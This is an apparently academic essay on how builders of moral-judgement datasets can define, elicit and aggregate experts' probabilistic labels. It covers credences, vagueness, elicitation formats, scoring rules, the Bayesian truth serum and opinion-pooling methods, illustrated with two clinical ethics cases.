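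According to Staffel's *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019), expressivists must find an attitude that comes in degrees and show that rational people's degrees of it must obey suitable constraints. The second task, if completed, would justify a label whose parts add up to 1. Beddor attempts both tasks by treating moral credence as the degree to which a person plans to blame. Bykvist and Olson had doubted that plans come in degrees. Beddor replies that a plan involves dispositions, which come in degrees, just as one statue can be more fragile than another. On this account, the degree of a plan is the proportion of relevant situations in which the person would act on it and stick to it. A proportion always lies between 0 and 1, and Beddor draws on an argument by Simon Goldstein that a rational person's degrees of planning also add up as probabilities do.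 Beddor grants that much of this is open to debate.

Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, proposes instead that moral doubt is the degree to which someone holds conflicting attitudes to the same thing. This is a good description of the experience in Case A, where concern for the brother conflicts with loyalty to the patient. It seems less suitable as the meaning of a label, because a doctor can be quite sure that she should tell the brother and still hate breaking her patient's trust.

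People who build datasets can do their work without settling this dispute. Both sides accept that people are more sure of some moral views than others, and that how sure someone is differs from how serious they think the matter is. A form therefore needs a separate question for each. The dispute is about whether anything beyond people's attitudes could make 0.40 the correct number. Since even realists can't look up the moral facts, both sides would have to test a model against people's judgements.

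### Borderline cases

People sometimes hesitate over a label even when they have nothing left to find out. Someone who has counted every hair on a man's half-bald head, for example, may still hesitate to call him bald. Moral terms have borderline cases too. Suppose a hospital lets doctors break confidentiality only to prevent "serious" harm, and a gene gives its carriers a 1 per cent risk of cardiac arrest each year. An expert might know that figure, accept the policy, and still answer 50 per cent when asked whether the harm is serious. On the most common view of vagueness, her 50 per cent isn't a guess at a hidden answer, because the word "serious" has no exact boundary. A minority of philosophers, called epistemicists, think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know, so they would treat her answer as an ordinary credence.

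The two kinds of number also combine differently. If someone is 50 per cent sure of each of two unrelated claims, she should be 25 per cent sure that both are true. But a man who is borderline bald and borderline tall seems just as borderline a case of "bald and tall". Fuzzy logic, a system for reasoning with degrees of truth, usually takes the smaller of the two values, here 0.5. Treating degrees of truth as probabilities gives the wrong answer for such combinations.

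Most of the doubt in Case A is probably not of this kind. One interviewee in the kidney study expected to lose sleep over the decision, but people don't usually lose sleep over whether a half-bald man is bald. Still, an expert who thinks a case has no definite answer shouldn't have to write 0.5, which would look the same as being evenly torn. A form can offer "there is no definite answer" as a separate option. For such a case, the probabilities of "permissible" and "impermissible" may not describe anything, even though they add up to 1.

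### Scores for ethical theories

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a set of 450 moral dilemmas and scored each one on how closely it fits consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. The three scores add up to 1, and a dilemma about a broken promise might get 0.7 for deontology. They wanted the labels to describe the moral reasoning in a case instead of giving a single verdict.

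That 0.7 is not the probability that the action is wrong. Deontology might condemn the action or require it, and the benchmark stores the moral verdict in a separate field. The score is also not a credence in deontology, since a committed consequentialist can recognise that a story is mostly about duty. Aijaz and colleagues say that a case's position among the theories also expresses confidence that the action is right or wrong, but that confidence cannot be worked out from the scores alone. An action that all three theories condemn could score 0.33 for each, although its wrongness is not in doubt. To turn such scores into a probability that the action is wrong, a builder would need each theory's verdict on the action and someone's credence in each theory.

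The language model DeepSeek V3 produced the scores. Aijaz and colleagues chose it because it agreed more closely with human annotators than the other models they considered, and they treated its scores as the true values. The cases came mainly from an existing collection of first-person stories from online forums. The team used 30 cases for each of 15 narrower theories, such as Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. When they could not find enough real stories for a theory, they had DeepSeek write more.

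The main test was whether a classifier could identify the right theory among the 15. It did so in 88.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 85.6 per cent without the theory scores and 77.8 per cent with only the text. The published accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases, a fifth of the data. If the test set was that size, the classifier got three more cases right with the scores than without them. The scores were an input to the classifier, so its accuracy doesn't show whether they were right. Some improvement was also to be expected, because a high score for deontology helps to pick out the five narrower theories that belong to it.

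Aijaz and colleagues also used the entropy of the classifier's probabilities over the 15 theories as a measure of moral ambiguity. Entropy is 0 when one theory gets all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They found the outputs too spread out and lowered the temperature to 0.6, which cut the entropy from 1.66 to 0.61 without making the cases any less ambiguous. The classifier was more accurate when it was more confident, and Aijaz and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to people. That may be sensible, but with 30 examples per theory, a classifier can be uncertain because it has seen too few. This classifier also mostly confused related theories, such as Aristotelian and Stoic ethics, which may well agree on what to do.

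### Predicting opinion and stating what is right

A label built from people's votes or credences records their opinions. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that averaged opinion is no substitute for ethics. They mainly criticise Delphi, which classifies everyday actions. They say such a model can at best reproduce the result of polling the people behind its training data at the time. They contrast this with a famous contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess came very close. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but moral questions have no answer of that kind.

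Majorities have also held views that later generations rejected, including acceptance of slavery. Talat and colleagues point out that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe and is the majority view in some areas, so a model trained on average opinion there could learn to approve of discrimination. Societies correct such views through argument and dissent, and people can't argue with an average. The same objection applies when experts give the answers. In Case B, their mean credence of 0.80 in "permissible" does not show that the one who disagrees is mistaken.

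Delphi's developers could say what the probability stands for, because they described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which captures what people judge to be right rather than what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that this description doesn't fit what the model does. Someone who enters an action and reads "It's wrong" gets a verdict rather than a report of what people think. The developers also suggested that Delphi could reason about equity and inclusion, which goes beyond describing opinion.

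The descriptive defence can work if the output only describes what people would judge. "Four in five clinical ethicists would call this permissible" is a claim about clinical ethicists, and anyone can check it by asking more of them. But the defence fails once a hospital acts on the prediction, because someone has then decided that agreement among four in five ethicists is enough. Baum and Slavkovik make the more general point that deciding whose judgements count, how to collect them and how to combine them is itself a moral choice. Those who deploy the system have to defend that choice, and they can't do so just by showing that its predictions match opinion.

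Talat and colleagues also found that the labels could mean different things. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" to both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon. These are matters of comfort, health and religious rules at least as much as morality. If some answers concern health and others concern duty, a vote share of 0.7 mixes answers to different questions.

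### Fixing the meaning in advance

Builders can prevent most of these confusions by completing the sentence "A label of 0.7 means that …" before collecting any data, and rejecting any version that two colleagues could interpret differently. The choice depends on what the system's users need to know. The label should be a vote share if they want to know how an ethics committee would vote, and a credence if they want to know how sure experts are. Seriousness and scores for ethical theories each need a separate label.

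The record that accompanies the dataset should then state:

- the exact claim, including whether "wrong" means morally wrong, illegal or unwise
- whose judgement the number describes, and whether it is a credence, a vote share or something else
- which facts the experts should take as given, and what they should do about missing ones
- the wording of the question, including any option for cases with no definite answer
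- what a tester should compare the model's output with

For Case A, the central entry would be "each expert's credence that it is morally permissible, all things considered, for the doctor to tell the brother, given only what the description says". The 0.60 from the expert with the detailed views therefore includes her doubt about whether the brother already knows. A builder who wanted only her moral doubt would state in the description that he doesn't know. Her answer would then rise to 0.67, which nobody could work out from the 0.60 alone.

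## Asking experts how sure they are

After deciding what the label measures, such as each expert's credence that telling the brother in Case A is permissible, a dataset's builder has to write a question that gets this number from people. Researchers have mainly used four formats for this question.

| Format | Sample wording for Case A | Conversion into a probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
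| Percentage | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that telling the brother is permissible?" | Divide by 100, so 60 becomes 0.60 |
| Verdict and confidence | "Is telling the brother permissible? How sure are you: unsure, slightly sure, fairly sure or certain?" | The builder chooses a number for each word |
| Yes, no or unsure | "Is telling him permissible: yes, no or unsure? Is it impermissible: yes, no or unsure?" | "Yes" counts 1, "unsure" 1 or 0.5, and "no" 0, and the builder divides by the total |
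| Forecast | "Out of 100 clinical ethicists, how many would call it permissible?" | Divide by 100, which gives a predicted vote share |

### Percentages

Collins and colleagues worked out a full procedure for collecting percentages in their picture-labelling study. They recruited 248 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw 27 photographs and, for each photograph, chose from ten labels. They typed percentages for the one or two labels they thought most probable and ticked any they thought were definitely wrong.

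Answers like these usually need completing. Someone who gives 70 per cent to "truck" and 20 per cent to "automobile" leaves 10 per cent unassigned. If the builder spreads that evenly over the eight other labels, each gets 1.25 per cent. If the person has ruled out five of those eight, the builder can instead spread it over the remaining three, which get 3.33 per cent each. Collins and colleagues tried both methods. In the second, they also set aside a small share for labels that a person had neither chosen nor ruled out, even if the percentages already came to 100.

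This problem arises when a moral question has three possible answers, such as "required", "optional" and "forbidden", but not when it has only two, because any probability an expert does not assign to "permissible" must then belong to "impermissible".

The format needed about six annotators per image instead of 51, but it took more time overall. Each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a hard label, so six answers took about 192 seconds per image, while 51 hard labels took about 92.

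The 32 seconds covered five entries. Collins and colleagues assumed that each entry took the same time, so one label and one percentage would take 12.8 seconds, or 77 seconds for six people. The 12.8-second figure is an estimate, but it is closer than 32 seconds to what a two-answer moral question would need.

The extra time also matters less when a case takes long to read. A clinical ethicist who has spent ten minutes on Case A can type "60" in a few seconds. Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht (2014) trained models on medical labels that included how strongly the expert felt about each yes-or-no answer, in *Learning classification models with soft-label information*. According to their group's project page, the University of Pittsburgh's *Cost-effective labeling of data*, providing this extra information typically takes little work compared with the original assessment.

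The percentages were fairly steady, too. Two images in each batch appeared twice, and only about 7 per cent of people changed their most probable label the second time. Those who kept the same label changed its percentage by 6 points on average. However, the repeats appeared in the same short session, so some people may have remembered their first answers.

Collins and colleagues accept that people have biases when they judge probabilities and don't all use the scale in the same way. They still think percentages are worth using, because a hard label leaves out even more information.

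### Confidence in words

Some experts find it unnatural to put a number on a moral opinion and may prefer to choose from a few words. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a verdict on everyday dilemmas and then for their confidence: uncertain, somewhat uncertain, somewhat certain or certain. Annotators had earlier used a similar four-step scale to rate how certain the writers of online comments seemed, and they agreed more with four steps than with five (0.69 against 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). An even number of steps also leaves no neutral midpoint, so respondents have to lean one way. Xue and Hauskrecht, in *Active Learning of Classification Models with Likert-Scale Feedback*, also use a rating scale to record uncertainty.

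A model needs numbers, so the builder has to convert the words. Suppose an expert answers "permissible" and "fairly sure" on the form in the table above. One simple rule spaces the four words evenly between 0.5 and 1. If *k* is 0 for "unsure" and 3 for "certain", then

$$p = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{k}{3}$$

"Fairly sure" has *k* = 2, so the label is 0.83. Had the expert answered "impermissible" and "fairly sure", the builder would subtract this from 1 and get 0.17. Other rules are just as reasonable:

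| Confidence in "permissible" | Even steps from 0.5 to 1 | Middle of four equal bands | Builder's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Slightly sure | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fairly sure | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Certain | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The same answer becomes 0.83, 0.81 or 0.75, and a system that acts only above 0.8 would act on the first two but not the third. Spacing the values evenly also turns both an unsure "permissible" and an unsure "impermissible" into 0.50, so the label no longer shows which way the expert leaned.

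Using the confidence rating itself as the probability is worse. Chen and colleagues rescaled their four confidence levels to run from 0 to 1, which suits their statistics. But if a builder took that figure as the probability of "permissible", an expert's answer of "permissible, uncertain" would get a label of 0, as if she were certain the act was impermissible.

Builders can reduce the guesswork by printing a range beside each word, such as "fairly sure (75 to 90 per cent)". They can also ask each expert once what number she attaches to each word, to account for differences between people.

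*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) converts its ratings differently. It takes everyday actions from Social-Chemistry-101, a crowd-sourced collection that gives each action a rating from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) and an agreement score from 0 to 4. The paper divides each rating by 2, then multiplies it by a confidence weight, which is the agreement score divided by 4. An action rated −1 with full agreement therefore gets the same strength, 0.5, as an action rated −2 with half agreement.

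That may suit the paper's purpose, which is to grade how typical an action is of right or wrong conduct, but the result isn't a credence because it mixes confidence with seriousness. The agreement score is also one worker's guess about how many people would agree, rather than a measure of actual agreement, because the paper kept only Social-Chemistry-101 entries with a single worker.

A confidence question must also specify what the confidence is about. An expert who reads "How sure are you?" under Case A could think it refers to the facts, the wording of the case or the moral verdict. The annotation guide for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) introduced a separate "Confidence" label for moral themes in online comments, which records how sure the annotator is about what the commenter meant.

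### Yes, no or unsure for every option

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) avoids percentages. It cites findings that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates, meaning that their numbers don't match how often they are right.

In the research they cite, people were very overconfident when they had to give a range that should contain an unknown quantity, but showed little general overconfidence on questions with two choices. "Permissible or impermissible?" has two choices, so the objection to percentages is weaker for Case A than for a task with many possible answers.

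Pavlovic and colleagues showed annotators images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9 on each image. Survey research has found that people asked to tick all the answers that apply tend to pick the first plausible one and barely consider the rest, while asking about each answer separately makes them consider each one. The instructions included no examples of well-expressed doubt, since examples might have steered the answers.

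The paper's main text gives the number of annotators as 480, but an appendix gives 160, from three countries. The larger figure fits the data, because 480 people labelling about 70 images each would produce roughly the 33,600 annotations in the dataset. The 160 may be the number per country.

The conversion again depends on a choice, here how much "unsure" should count. Suppose an expert in Case A answers "yes" to "permissible" and "unsure" to "impermissible". Pavlovic and colleagues tried two rules. If "unsure" counts as much as "yes", the label is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If it counts half as much, the label is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

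Both rules can also erase doubt. If an annotator answers "unsure" for the digit 7 and "no" for the other nine, all the weight goes to 7, so dividing by the total produces a label of 1. Pavlovic and colleagues record the doubt in a separate uncertainty score, the share of options that a person marked "unsure", but a builder who copied only the labels would lose it. Likewise, an expert who ruled out "required" and "forbidden" and was unsure about "optional" would produce a label of 1 for "optional".

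The format is also coarse because it uses only two answers. Even when "unsure" counts half, the only possible labels are 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. All five experts in Case A might well answer "unsure" to both questions, and the dataset would then not show that four of them lean towards "permissible".

But the format lets people reject every option. Pavlovic and colleagues put such answers in a separate category for images that are not digits. On a form for moral judgements, answering no to both options could mean that the case has no definite answer.

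The format seems to be quick. Annotators took about 14.6 minutes in total, or roughly 12.5 seconds per image for ten small judgements. Giving percentages took 32 seconds per image in Collins and colleagues' study, but the comparison is rough because digits are simpler than blurry photographs.

Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to specialised fields such as medical imaging, or to language tasks. They also say that their conversion ignores differences in how much doubt people need before they choose "unsure". One person's "unsure" may therefore be another's "yes", which is a smaller version of the problem they wanted to avoid. Neither team compared percentages with yes, no or unsure answers on the same items. Percentages seem better for experts answering a moral question with two possible answers, because they can distinguish 55% from 65%. The case for separate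 questions is stronger when there are several possible answers and people might overlook some of them.

### Forecasting colleagues' answers

An expert who doesn't want to admit an unpopular opinion may still be willing to say how many of her colleagues would hold it. Anyone can also check this forecast by asking the colleagues.

But an expert's forecast of how other experts would answer can differ from her own credence. In Case B, the expert who objects to switching off the ventilator has a credence of 0.25 in "permissible". She may still forecast that 90 out of 100 ethicists would call it permissible. If the builder used that figure as her credence, her label would be 0.90 for an action she thinks is probably wrong.

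The wording of a question can accidentally mix a person's own credence with their forecast of how others will answer. Collins and colleagues asked their annotators to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, because earlier research had found that taking other people's perspective produces more representative answers. Their percentages may therefore lie somewhere between the two. This probably matters little for a picture of a frog, where people who are unsure will expect others to be unsure too. On moral questions, people can be confident and still expect most others to disagree, so a form should ask for the credence and the forecast separately.

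### Rewarding honest numbers

People don't always report what they think. Crowd workers may want to finish quickly, and a senior doctor who is 60 per cent sure may say 90 to look decisive. Researchers often respond by dropping people who fail attention checks, but Neville and Williams (2025) point out in *Does Truth Pay?* that this can leave an unrepresentative sample. Dropping one person from a panel of five also removes a fifth of the data. Economists prefer to reward people in a way that makes honesty their best strategy.

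For questions with a checkable answer, a proper scoring rule does this. It is a formula that scores a stated probability once the outcome is known, and under which people expect their best score when they state their true credence. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

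$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose an expert has a credence of 0.6 that the woman in Case A will let her doctor tell her brother if he asks again next month. If the expert reports 0.6, she will get a penalty of 0.16 if the woman agrees and 0.36 if she refuses. Her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, and if she claims to be certain, it is 0.40. For someone with credence *c*, the expected penalty is

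$$c(1-p)^2 + (1-c)p^2 = c(1-c) + (p-c)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she reports. The second is 0 when *p* equals *c* and grows as they move apart, so she does best by telling the truth.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference between *p* and *o*, without squaring, her average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so she would do better by claiming to be certain. The Brier score prevents this, but it does little to discourage small exaggerations. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 raises her expected penalty by only 0.01.

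Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the expert's credence that telling the brother is permissible, because no later event will show whether it was. The coding guide for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts with moral labels, treats moral values as subjective and likewise says that nobody can objectively determine whether a label is accurate.

Using the majority label as the outcome would reward experts for predicting the panel's vote instead of reporting their own credence. The expert in Case A with a credence of 0.40 may be 90 per cent sure that most of the panel will vote "permissible". Her expected penalty would then be 0.34 if she reports 0.40, but 0.09 if she reports 0.90.

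Scoring rules can still help experts prepare. A builder could have them practise on factual questions, such as whether patients in past cases changed their minds, and show the experts their scores. This practice may teach them to use the scale more carefully, but nobody can check directly whether the skill carries over to moral questions.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, proposed a method that rewards honest answers even when the correct answer is unknown. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. *Collective Revelation* lists three goals for such a method: it should make people truthful, give more weight to the better informed, and work when the truth is unknown. Proper scoring rules, prediction markets and the truth serum each achieve only some of these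 goals.

The serum gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who chooses answer *k* gets

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄* is the actual share of people who gave each answer, *ȳ* is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and *y* is the person's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and the positive constant *α* sets its weight.

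Suppose 100 ethicists consider Case B, and 80 answer "permissible" and 20 "impermissible". On average, they had predicted shares of 90 and 10 per cent. The first part of the score is ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 for those who answered "permissible" and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for the rest. The minority scores higher on this part because its answer was twice as common as the group had predicted.

Experts can expect the best score from answering honestly, provided that the others do too, because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. An ethicist who thinks it wrong to switch off the ventilator will usually expect that view to be more common than her opponents do, since she knows of at least one person who holds it, herself. She therefore expects "impermissible" to be more common than the average prediction, even if she knows that most people will disagree with her. The same reasoning applies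 to someone who thinks it permissible.

This argument makes strong assumptions. It needs many respondents who care about their scores and update their expectations as probability theory requires. They must also start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and those who share an opinion must draw the same conclusion from it. These last two assumptions are doubtful for clinical ethicists, since one who trained in a Catholic hospital and one who trained in a philosophy department may have very different ideas of what the profession thinks.

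The serum is also hard to use for credences on a small panel. The builder would have to divide the scale into bands, such as 0 to 20 per cent, and ask each expert to predict how many colleagues' credences will fall into each band. With five experts, each person changes a band's share by 0.2, and some bands will be empty, so the formula would have to take the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

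In 2021, Schoenegger found that the serum significantly changed people's answers on rating scales. Schoenegger and Verheyen then tried to replicate this in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the study's plan before the data were collected. They found no significant difference between people paid under the serum and people paid simply for taking part. Prelec's laboratory, on its page MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, lists projects on artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. All but the artistic judgements are subjects on which a correct answer may eventually emerge.

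Even if the serum worked perfectly, it would reward people for saying what they believe, whether the belief came from prejudice or insight. For a small panel of experts, the main temptation is probably to impress colleagues rather than to earn money, and promising to keep individual answers confidential is a cheaper way to deal with that than the serum.

### Before or after discussion

Experts who sit on the same ethics committee could discuss a case before they give their numbers. Chen and colleagues tested whether people change their moral judgements when they see only how others voted, which is much less than a discussion. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and used 54,827 verdicts from its users on who was at fault to measure how divided the users were over each dilemma.

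In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,159 participants to four groups. Each participant judged two dilemmas, giving a verdict and rating their confidence on the four-step scale. Before they answered again, one group saw what share of the forum's users agreed and disagreed with them, another saw how certain the users on each side seemed, and a third saw both. The control group saw nothing about other people and chose a topic label for the dilemma instead.

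Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or kept it with less confidence, and as strengthened if the participant kept it with more confidence. The rates for strengthening exclude participants who started at the top of the scale.

| What participants saw | Judgements weakened | Judgements strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
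| How divided others were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Seeing how divided others were tripled the rate at which judgements weakened, although participants had learned nothing new about the dilemma and read no arguments. Among those who saw the division, 27.3 per cent of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority, but only 7.9 per cent when the participant was in the majority. People in the majority were also more likely to become more confident.

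In a panel of experts, this kind of influence could make a close case look clear. Suppose the five experts in Case A learn that they voted four to one for "permissible". If all five then raise their credence by 0.10, with the one who disagreed moving from 0.40 to 0.50, the mean rises from 0.55 to 0.65. A model trained on the new mean would learn that the case for telling the brother is stronger than the experts originally thought, even though they had only seen one another's votes.

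The participants were members of the public judging family quarrels and disputes at work, and they saw the opinions of strangers on Reddit. Clinical ethicists may be harder to sway, or easier, since their colleagues' opinions deserve more respect than those of strangers. Either way, collecting their answers privately before any discussion takes almost no extra effort.

There are also good reasons for experts to discuss a case before they give their credences. The experiment tested the effect of percentages alone, whereas colleagues in a discussion exchange reasons and facts. One of them might point out that early treatment could save the brother's life, or that he may already know about the gene. An expert who changes her credence in response has improved her judgement, and a label based on her first answer would record a judgement that overlooked the point. Chen and colleagues leave open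 whether the changes they measured were improvements, but they note that learning about disagreement can prompt people to examine their own views. Of the 458 participants who gave meaningful feedback, about a fifth mentioned learning, reflection or insight.

Discussion can also show that people understand the question differently. The gap between experienced and less experienced annotators in *The Moralization Corpus* arose even though they all had the same detailed instructions, so written definitions were evidently not enough. But people who agree on what the question means should not be pressured to agree on the answers. The guide for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* is meant to reduce disagreement among annotators, but it also warns against reducing it artificially.

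A builder can get most of both benefits by splitting the discussion in two. The experts first discuss what the question means and which facts to take as given, without revealing their verdicts, and then write down their credences privately. Next they discuss the case itself and privately answer again. The builder keeps both sets of answers because a large shift between them needs explaining. If the experts changed their answers because someone mentioned a new fact, the builder has to add that fact to the written description of the case, which is all the model is given.

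## Combining several experts' answers into one label

The experts' credences give the builder five numbers for each case, but most training programs need a single label. The obvious choice is the plain average, which gives 0.55 for Case A and 0.80 for Case B. Averaging on a different scale gives 0.88 for Case B, and a popular statistical model that works from yes-or-no answers can give more than 0.99. The results differ because the methods rest on different assumptions about why the experts disagree.

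### Plain and weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each expert's credence *c* by a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1:

$$\text{label} = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

A plain average of five experts gives each a weight of 0.2, which makes the label in Case B 0.80. Counting the dissenter twice lowers the label from 0.80 to 0.71. Counting her half as much as each of her colleagues instead raises it from 0.80 to 0.86.

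Unequal weights make sense for weather forecasters, because anyone can check whose past forecasts came true. Nobody has that kind of track record on Case A. A builder could weight experts by seniority or years of practice instead, but the label would then partly record the builder's opinion about whose moral judgement is better.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish two aims for a combined probability: representing everyone's opinions fairly, and getting as close as possible to the truth. They argue that the first aim can justify linear averages, weighted or not, but the second cannot. A label that stands for "the panel's average credence" is meant to represent opinions fairly, so equal weights are a sensible default.

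A plain average can still mislead if people use the scale differently. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) shows that, in its model of personal rating scales, the average doesn't converge to the right quality score even with unlimited raters. Credences have a more definite meaning than ratings from 1 to 10, but an expert who never writes anything above 0.8 would still lower the average on cases that clearly deserve a higher credence.

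### Averaging in log-odds

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, *c*/(1 − *c*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. This is the same scale as the raw score *z* that a model produces before the sigmoid. To average in log-odds, the builder converts each credence, takes the mean and applies the sigmoid to the result. For Case B:

| Expert | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
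|---|---|---|---|
| First, second and fourth | 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| Third | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Fifth | 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Mean of all five | 0.80 | | 1.99 |

The sigmoid turns 1.99 into 0.88. The result is higher than 0.80 because log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so the four confident experts count for more than the fifth, who is less sure. In Case A, where everyone is near the middle, both methods give 0.55.

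This rule gives confident answers more influence than a plain average does, whether they are near 0 or near 1. If the fifth expert had written 0.001, the log-odds average would be 0.70, below the plain average of 0.75. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), credences of 0.001 and 0.5 combine to about 0.03, whereas their plain average is 0.25. A single credence of exactly 0 makes the label 0, so builders have to cap extreme answers, and the cap they pick affects the label.

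In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each pooling rule gives the correct probability for two sources. Averaging is correct when one of two alternatives applies and nobody knows which. For example, if a claim about "Cambridge" has a probability of 0.3 for the English city and 0.8 for the American one, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 0.55. Multiplying the sources' odds is correct when they have independent evidence and both started from even odds. Two reports of 0.8 then combine to 0.94.

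Multiplying the odds would give 0.74 for Case A and 0.99995 for Case B. But the experts all read the same description, so this would count much of the same information five times. Dietrich and List recommend multiplication only for private information. When people share their information, they prefer the geometric average, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as averaging log-odds. For moral labels, the plain average has the clearest interpretation because it is the expected credence of a randomly chosen panel member.

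Tammet and colleagues prove that with two experts, the plain average, the log-odds average and the multiplied odds always give labels on the same side of 0.5. A test that only counts correct yes-or-no decisions therefore can't show which rule is better. With three experts, the rules can give labels on different sides. For example, credences of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.02 have a plain average of 0.54 but a log-odds average of 0.41.

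Plain averages also behave more predictably with three possible answers. Suppose one expert gives "required", "optional" and "forbidden" probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The plain average keeps "forbidden" at 0.20, but the geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1, raises it to 0.22. Dietrich and List cite a proof that, with more than two possible answers, only linear averages both preserve unanimous opinions and base the result for each answer solely on the probabilities people gave it.

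### What an average hides

Averaging gives a label of 0.5 both when four experts all write 0.5 and when they write 1, 1, 0 and 0. The label therefore doesn't show whether the experts are all undecided or are certain and contradict one another. Averaging in log-odds doesn't help, because the 1s and 0s still cancel out after capping.

The uncertainty in a plain average *p* has two parts, which a short formula separates:

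$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}_{\text{experts' own doubt}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

| | Label | Own doubt | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Experts at 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Case A | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Case B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Almost all the uncertainty in Case A is doubt that the experts share, whereas about half the uncertainty in Case B is disagreement between them. A hospital might look for more facts in Case A and call a meeting in Case B. The label alone doesn't show which response is needed, so the builder should store the disagreement as a second number. Some training methods, such as a Dirichlet-multinomial output layer, can also use the spread in the experts' answers.

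Another option is to record a range, such as 0.40 to 0.65 for Case A and 0.25 to 0.95 for Case B. The survey *opinion pooling* covers this approach as "imprecise probabilities". A range shows how much the experts disagree, but one expert's unusual answer can make it very wide, and standard training losses need a single distribution.

### Models with a hidden true answer

A different family of methods assumes that each case has one true answer, which nobody can observe, and that the experts are fallible judges of it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known version for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently. The program estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together, in a loop:

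1. Guess the true answer to each case, usually from the vote shares.
2. Compare each expert's answers with these guesses. This gives an estimate of how often she says "permissible" when that is the true answer, and how often she says "impermissible" when that is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

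The third step uses Bayes' rule. If π is the share of cases whose true answer is *k*, and θ is the estimated rate at which expert *j* gives the answer *y* in such cases, then

$$P(z=k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(y_j \mid k)$$

Suppose the panel from Case B gives yes-or-no answers to a hundred cases. The fifth expert believes that ending life support is always wrong and otherwise judges much as her colleagues do. The loop might settle on an accuracy of 90 per cent for each of the other four, in both permissible and impermissible cases. It counts the fifth expert's answers on life support as errors, so it might estimate that she says "permissible" in only half of the truly permissible cases and "impermissible" in 90 per cent of the truly impermissible ones.

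If both answers are equally common, the calculation for Case B compares 0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 0.328 with 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009, which gives a label of 0.9997. Case A would get the same label from this panel because the votes are the same, even though no expert there had a credence above 0.65. The label is the probability that "permissible" is the true answer, assuming that a true answer exists and that the experts err independently. It doesn't measure how sure the experts are or how much they agree.

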